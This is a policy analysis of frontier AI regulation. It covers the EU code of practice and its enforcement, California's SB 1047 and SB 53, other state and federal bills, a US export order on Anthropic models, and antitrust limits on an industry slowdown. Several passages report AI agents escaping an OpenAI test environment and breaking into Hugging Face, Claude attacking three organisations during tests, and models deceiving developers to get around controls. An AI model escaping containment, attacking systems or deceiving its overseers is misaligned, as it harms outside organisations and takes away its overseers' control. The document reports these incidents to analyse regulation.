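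Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can show that it complies by following the code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate.

Companies also had a reason to help finish the code. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 117*, the Commission could impose common rules if no code was ready in time or if the AI Office found it inadequate. This threat is close to the standard form of the shadow of hierarchy. The threat of state action continues after companies sign, because the Commission can still penalise them for breaching the Act. The European plastics industry, by contrast, regulated itself without public supervision.

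### The drafting and the rule on outside testing

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts in September 2024 to chair four working groups. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names nine chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI. About 1,000 participants commented on successive drafts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* lists model developers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups among them. The model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

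The third draft, in March 2025, contained two commitments for all developers and sixteen more for those whose models pose systemic risk. The drafters left out performance indicators, which are measurable targets, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead, according to the European Commission (2025). An outsider can check a numerical target more easily than a company's report on itself, so the change probably made breaches harder to prove. But AI testing methods change quickly, and a target fixed in 2025 might soon have measured the wrong thing.

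The rule on outside testing also changed during the drafting. Under the first draft, from November 2024, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" (quoted by The Decoder). The draft suggested the AI Office and outside evaluators as possible testers. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the final code requires independent external evaluators unless a company has already shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

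The first exception makes sense for a slightly improved version of a model that outsiders have already tested. The second prevents a shortage of qualified evaluators from blocking a release, but a company could exploit it by offering terms that few evaluators would accept. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the company's efforts were reasonable.

The final code is stricter about the testing itself. Companies must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Such access matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out once someone gets around its safeguards. The word "sufficient" in the first draft could have left companies more room to offer a superficial test. The final test is therefore more demanding, but companies have more ways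 to avoid it. It is unclear from the wording alone who asked for each change, and the chairs may have added the exceptions for practical reasons of their own.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that signed could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These incentives put pressure on companies to sign but don't force them to.

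Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It objected that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed no part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes an earlier confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU.

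### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, inspect models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Three per cent of the annual rate of revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would be about $420 million, more than twice the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Until August 2027, the Commission cannot enforce the rules against models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

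The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues". It had held them for a year before it gained its new powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal talks.

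By then the Commission also had serious incidents to examine. In July, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

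Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far the Commission has not fined a model developer under the Act.

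If the agents ran on unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the Act's duties did not yet apply, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's development, and the Commission expects them to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Both requirements would make less sense if the Act ignored everything before release. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

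Enforcement also depends on what developers notice and report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. In her view, companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A regulator that relies on developers' reports will miss incidents the developers don't notice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results.

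That would take more staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could be particularly useful for incidents that a company knows about but doesn't report.

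Politics may restrain the Commission more than staffing does. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If the United States answered a fine on OpenAI with tariffs, the tariffs could cost the EU more than the fine cost OpenAI. Developers that expect the Commission to avoid such a conflict have less reason to fear the fines.

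### Whether developers had too much influence

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting of the code in April 2025. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules on advanced AI, according to Euronews (2025). Their evidence came from interviews and lobbying papers. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that the companies they accused included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The two groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

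In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) objected that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting was ending. Access at that stage is valuable because other participants have little time to respond to whatever a company obtains.

The Commission had good reasons to consult developers closely. Developers know which tests their models can undergo, and a code that none of them signed would have achieved little. But a large developer could also make the code less useful by refusing to sign, which gave it bargaining power that civil society groups lacked.

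Unequal access doesn't prove that the companies got what they wanted. The drafters dropped the performance indicators but kept external testing and required companies to give evaluators more than a finished product. Meta had access to the process and still refused to sign, which is some evidence that industry didn't control the result, though companies could have weakened the code without making it acceptable to Meta. Publishing what each developer asked for in the separate workshops would let outsiders judge their effect much better.

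Developers also stayed in contact with the AI Office after the drafting ended. The signatories set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the code consistently. The taskforce may influence how strictly the office interprets vague terms such as "reasonable efforts".

### Whether the state went too far

The rule on external testing gives some support to Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of very capable models to test them but does not mention external experts, which the code adds. Yet Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act itself obliges these developers to have external experts test their models. If the Commission treats the code's methods as duties under the Act, a company that declined to sign the code could still be bound by most of it.

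The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires evaluations "reflecting the state of the art". Once most leading developers have promised to use outside evaluators, a company that relies only on internal tests may well fall short of that standard. Meta can still try to prove that its internal tests are as good, and it can challenge any fine in the EU's courts. A company that refuses therefore has more protection than Anthropic had when it refused the Pentagon's terms, because the Act lets it propose another way of complying.

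The American government opposed the code during drafting as harmful to innovation, and its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission against it. American officials can also point out that developers often sell the same model worldwide, so European rules on testing may affect Americans who had no vote on them. However, the Act covers every company that offers a model in the EU, including European ones, and Europeans have an obvious interest in the safety of models used in Europe. An American developer can avoid the duties by staying out of that market, though few could easily afford to.

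The EU has already loosened other parts of the Act. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place.

### The exclusion of military AI

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. EU lawmakers kept the exclusion when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows.

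*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act justifies the exclusion of military AI by citing the EU's treaties and by arguing that public international law is the more appropriate framework. The treaties leave national security to each member state, so covering it in the Act would have raised a real question about the EU's powers. The argument from international law is less convincing after the Geneva talks, which left open whether any specific rules on autonomous weapons will be binding.

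The most developed public system for supervising AI models therefore leaves military uses to national governments. If a European defence ministry wanted a supplier to drop the two limits that Anthropic defended, its freedom to use the model in autonomous weapons or for surveillance in the name of national security would depend on the contract, national law and any applicable European or international rules other than the Act. The government would again have a conflict of interest, as both the customer and one of the rule-makers.

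The model itself can still fall under the Act, because the exclusion refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to the models underlying them. If a developer sells one model to banks, hospitals and an army, it must test and secure that model because of its civilian customers. The army's target-selection software, built on the same model, is exempt. A model built only for a defence ministry is a harder case. The exclusion doesn't mention models, but the same article protects member states' powers over national security. A government would probably cite those powers to keep the AI Office from inspecting the model.

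## California: from a vetoed bill to a negotiated law

California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also tried to regulate how companies develop frontier models. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, which put detailed safety duties in the statute itself, whereas the EU left the details to a later code. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, also by Wiener, called SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the country's first law on frontier AI safety.

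### What the two bills required

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the final text of SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, plus some large modifications of such models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the most duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
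| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Before training | Secure the model, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Before release | Test the model, add safeguards and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model; large developers must summarise their risk assessments |
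| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the state's emergency office; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | All employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
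| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's computing threshold, published safety document, incident reports, whistleblower protection and plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the duties before training, the ban on risky releases, the audit and the yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. It also dropped the requirement that cloud companies check customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. Among other additions, it requires large developers to report to the state, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

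The release ban was the most important provision lost from SB 1047. It would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a company from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The developer writes the framework, so it decides how much risk is too much. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is still stricter than the rules Google faced when it deleted its weapons pledge, since no law required Google to follow the pledge while it was in place or to justify deleting it.

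SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger fines. A developer whose model cost $1 billion in computing power could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could have sought damages as well. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is less than 0.01% of the annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Bad publicity probably deters a company of that size more than the fine does.

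Neither bill would have done much to restrain the Pentagon, because neither applies where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### The veto and the expert report

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short.

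In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

SB 53 does not resolve either objection. It uses the same computing threshold, applies most of its duties only to high-revenue companies, and still ignores the setting in which people use a model. Newsom's stated reasons for the veto therefore don't explain why he accepted the second bill. The lighter burden on developers is a better explanation, although a badly drawn threshold also does less damage when the duties attached to it are light.

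After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopted key elements of the report.

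SB 53 only weakly adopted the advice on third parties. A July 2025 version would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030. The final law requires a developer only to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part in testing a new model, so a developer can comply by disclosing that none did.

### Where the developers and sponsors stood

Wiener presented SB 1047 as a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill's sponsors included Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the risks, rather than a state. Meta feared that developers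 would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for how others used them.

Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, objecting to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to a new state body to oversee development. That body was already in the bill when the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in spring 2024 (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024). Lawmakers met many of Anthropic's objections that August. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he wasn't certain.

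Encode also sponsored SB 53, with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. Meta called it a positive step, while Google did not publicly endorse it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. The law lets California accept compliance with a federal standard instead, but only for incident reporting and only if the standard is at least roughly as strict. Signing the European code doesn't count as compliance.

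### Incidents and evidence of compliance

SB 53 defines a critical incident so narrowly that OpenAI may well not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, though it could have done so voluntarily. The agents did things their developer had not asked for, and SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if such behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

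The public has little evidence about compliance so far. Incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' complaints are exempt from the state's public-records law. The emergency office and the attorney general will publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027. Until then, outsiders must rely mostly on developers' published frameworks and release reports. These are weak evidence that the law has changed anything, because the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as SB 53 notes.

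One complaint shows how hard a framework can be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes its own limit in ambiguous terms can defend itself by choosing the looser meaning. A court might reject that meaning, but only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53. No public penalty seems to have followed by early December.

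### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom, in his signing statement, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill originally banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended law resembles SB 53 and has no release ban, so governors in two states removed the same ban. It is stricter than SB 53 in other ways, requiring incident reports within 72 hours and allowing fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it has no compliance record yet.

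Illinois's law, SB 315, restored another duty that California had dropped, the requirement for audits. In September 2026 California added two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which two large developers supported. AB 1405 began as a bill requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits.

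That early version shows why a developer might welcome audits for its own benefit. A certificate can reassure customers, and it is worth much more if it also protects the company in court. The audits can still be useful, depending on whether the auditor can fail a paying client without losing the next contract.

California's model has also met federal resistance. Utah's HB 286, by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, used the same computing threshold and 15-day deadline as SB 53. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

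### The FRONTIER Act and federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order is not a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president cannot cancel state laws.

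Congress can override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft's duties for developers drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws. The sponsors then split the draft and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

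This bill would do more than SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would require yearly independent audits of large developers. Those that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. Breaking the disclosure, audit or assessment rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. Losing control of a model would count as a critical incident, and the summary mentions no requirement that anyone be injured.

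The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order based on new findings. Violating an order would bring fines of up to $10 million per violation for each day, but a developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. SB 1047 also included a power to stop a dangerous release, but a court would have made that decision from the start. The bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

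In exchange, states could not impose new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. On 19 November she released a revised outline in which federal law would set a minimum standard and more protective state laws would remain in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trahan had not released the full text either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

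The case for a single national rule is that developers sell the same model in every state. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general but a weak objection to SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Fiefia answered at the same event that three years without new state rules is "a lifetime in AI".

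A federal floor would let states respond to new risks, but it could be hard to apply. For example, federal law might require a report within 72 hours whenever a developer loses control of a model, while a state requires one within 24 hours but only if someone is hurt. The state rule has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents, so a court would have to decide whether it is more protective. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by comparing laws duty by duty, or by letting states add requirements without replacing any federal ones.

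### Whether the developers wrote their own terms

Critics of the industry can point out that SB 53 omits many of the duties developers had fought, has each company set its own risk limits and imposes a fine that a large developer would hardly notice. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the stricter earlier bill, endorsed this one. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI failed to get California to accept the European code as a substitute, and all of them now have to report on internal use and protect whistleblowers. Newsom, who could veto the bill, also had his own reasons for wanting a lighter law, including the AI industry's importance to California. The public record does not show how far the companies changed his mind.

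Wiener's allies can reply that Newsom would only sign a modest law, and that it gave later legislators something to build on. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as its vote on SB 1047, so the legislature was not the obstacle. Later laws in other states partly support the allies' view. Illinois brought back audits within about a year and New York shortened the reporting deadline, but neither restored the ban on unreasonably risky releases. States have made it easier to check whether a developer follows its own rules, but the developer still decides which risks are acceptable.

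Whether states can go further depends on whether federal law preempts theirs. In October 2026, a draft leaked of a federal bill that Anthropic was reportedly offering to lawmakers. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, it had stronger preemption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, found it weaker in places than existing state laws and the framework Anthropic had published in June. That framework had opposed preemption unless federal rules at least matched its own strongest proposals. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft appeared to stop states from suspending dangerous models while making it very hard for the federal government to do so.

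Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, gave Anthropic some credit for proposing audits with continuing access. He suggested that the emergency powers may be weak because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. That fear is reasonable after the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, but it also serves the interests of a company that doesn't want its models suspended. It does not explain why auditors would need no government licence, another gap Bullock noticed. He expected auditors to compete for developers' business by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

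## Washington in 2026: an export order, a call to slow down and a voluntary accord

California ended up with no power to stop a risky release. Without waiting for a new law, the federal government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to keep two models from foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers the same day. Between then and late September, the heads of several developers said that the industry should slow down. Slowing down hurts a company that does it alone, and it may be illegal for several companies to do together. On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies.

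### The export order of June

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for the government to evaluate frontier models before release. PPC Land calls this a full circle, because on his first day back in office, 17 months earlier, Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order, which required developers to share safety-test results with the government. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the new policy an important step.

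Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anyone could use Fable 5, which sends risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing either one to any foreign national, and the company shut both off late that evening, according to Kahn (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, DW reports. Americans lost access too, presumably because an online service rarely knows its users' citizenship.

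Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. These powers normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls in a letter of 30 June, which told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

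It is less clear that these powers cover a chatbot. A customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model, and the department had generally advised that selling access to software over the internet is not in itself an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Lau and colleagues report that in November the department was still closing a gap that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, which suggests that the rules had not clearly covered remote access. Anthropic could therefore have argued that the June order read "export" too broadly, but no court ruled on the question before Lutnick withdrew the order.

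The government cited national security. The obvious worry was that the models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but public accounts of the order don't identify a test result or incident that made it urgent. Months later, Harris and Cho still wrote in an analysis for Congress that the department had "reportedly" imposed the controls, probably because they had no published order to cite. Nationality is also a crude measure of the risk, since the order would have let a criminal with an American passport keep using Fable 5 while barring a French hospital's security team from it.

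In May Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. The order cost the company only a fraction of that, because the two models it covered were three days old and earlier versions of Claude were unaffected. But the order showed that the government could halt a company's commercial sales as well as stop buying from it.

The US lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. DW reports that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on a protocol for AI, and that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Officials had punished Anthropic in February for restricting its model too much, then stopped it in June from selling one that was apparently not restricted enough. The two positions are consistent,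 because a government can want few limits on its own use of a model and strict limits on everyone else's. But an official who holds both is a poor judge of whether a supplier's safeguards are excessive.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). In early August the White House went over its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy, and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Officials have some reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it has seen, but much less reason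 to hide the procedure, such as how long a review takes and who makes the decision.

### Why a developer finds it hard to slow down alone

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules on dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new version took effect on 24 February, the same day as the company's meeting with Hegseth, apparently by coincidence. That week, Anthropic also refused to give up two limits on how a customer could use its models.

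An invented example shows why it might have done so. Suppose two developers each earn 5 units from sales when they move at the same speed. If one slows down alone, it loses 3 units to the other. Each developer that races also adds 2 units of expected harm to both companies, through accidents and the resulting public anger. If both slow down, each keeps 5. If both race, each is left with 5 − 4 = 1. If only one races, it gets 8 − 2 = 6, and the cautious one gets 2 − 2 = 0. Whatever its rival does, a developer is 1 unit better off racing, so both race and end with 1 instead of 5. The example leaves out harm to everyone else, which would make the outcome worse.

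A developer with a long lead, however, might lose only 1 unit of sales by slowing down. It would then gain overall, because it would avoid 2 units of harm. Anthropic's revised policy fits this reasoning. But the leading developers have released comparable models within weeks of one another, so a company could keep such a policy for years without ever having to pause.

Restraint can also attract customers. Harris and Cho report that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after Trump cut Anthropic off, and that some people uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. But Anthropic had refused one buyer and could still sell its best model to everyone else, whereas a developer that delays a model has nothing new to offer the customers who admire its restraint.

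In July staff at several developers signed a letter on the pace of development. They cannot commit their employers, but a letter signed by staff across companies at least addresses the right problem, which no single company can solve. Amodei took up the same problem in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea of slowing down (Sputnik, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

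Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A company could carry out this proposal alone more easily than the others, because hosting evaluators would lose it few sales. The evaluators could also make the other two proposals more practical. A developer that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rivals have done so too, and an outside evaluator with access to their training runs could report this without revealing their secrets.

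### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had benefits, and executives can go to prison for making one. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release no stronger model for six months, a court might well treat that as an agreement to limit output.

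A safety motive would probably not protect them. The association in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument. It held that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and that people who thought competition too dangerous in their industry should ask Congress for an exception.

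Developers still have several lawful options. Each can slow down by itself, and all of them can lobby together for a law that slows everyone. They can also agree on common testing methods, and courts judge such agreements by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon had threatened to use against Anthropic. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defence against competition claims. Someone would first have to persuade Trump, who opposed a slowdown, arguing that the United States could not let China take the lead.

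The law is strict for good reason, because a pause would preserve the leading companies' advantage and let them earn more from their existing models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those companies want a pause for safety, profit or both. Smaller developers would bear much of the burden without having taken part in the agreement. If a slowdown is justified, this is an argument for having a public body approve it, with a fixed end date and room for companies behind the frontier to catch up.

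### The dialogue with China

Trump's objection repeats the problem of the two developers on a larger scale, because an American agreement would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The two governments have begun to talk about it. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

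These arrangements don't limit either country's models, but the incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. A pact to slow down would be much harder to reach, because each government would have to let the other inspect its data centres, which could expose the secrets it most wants to protect.

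### The accord of 29 September

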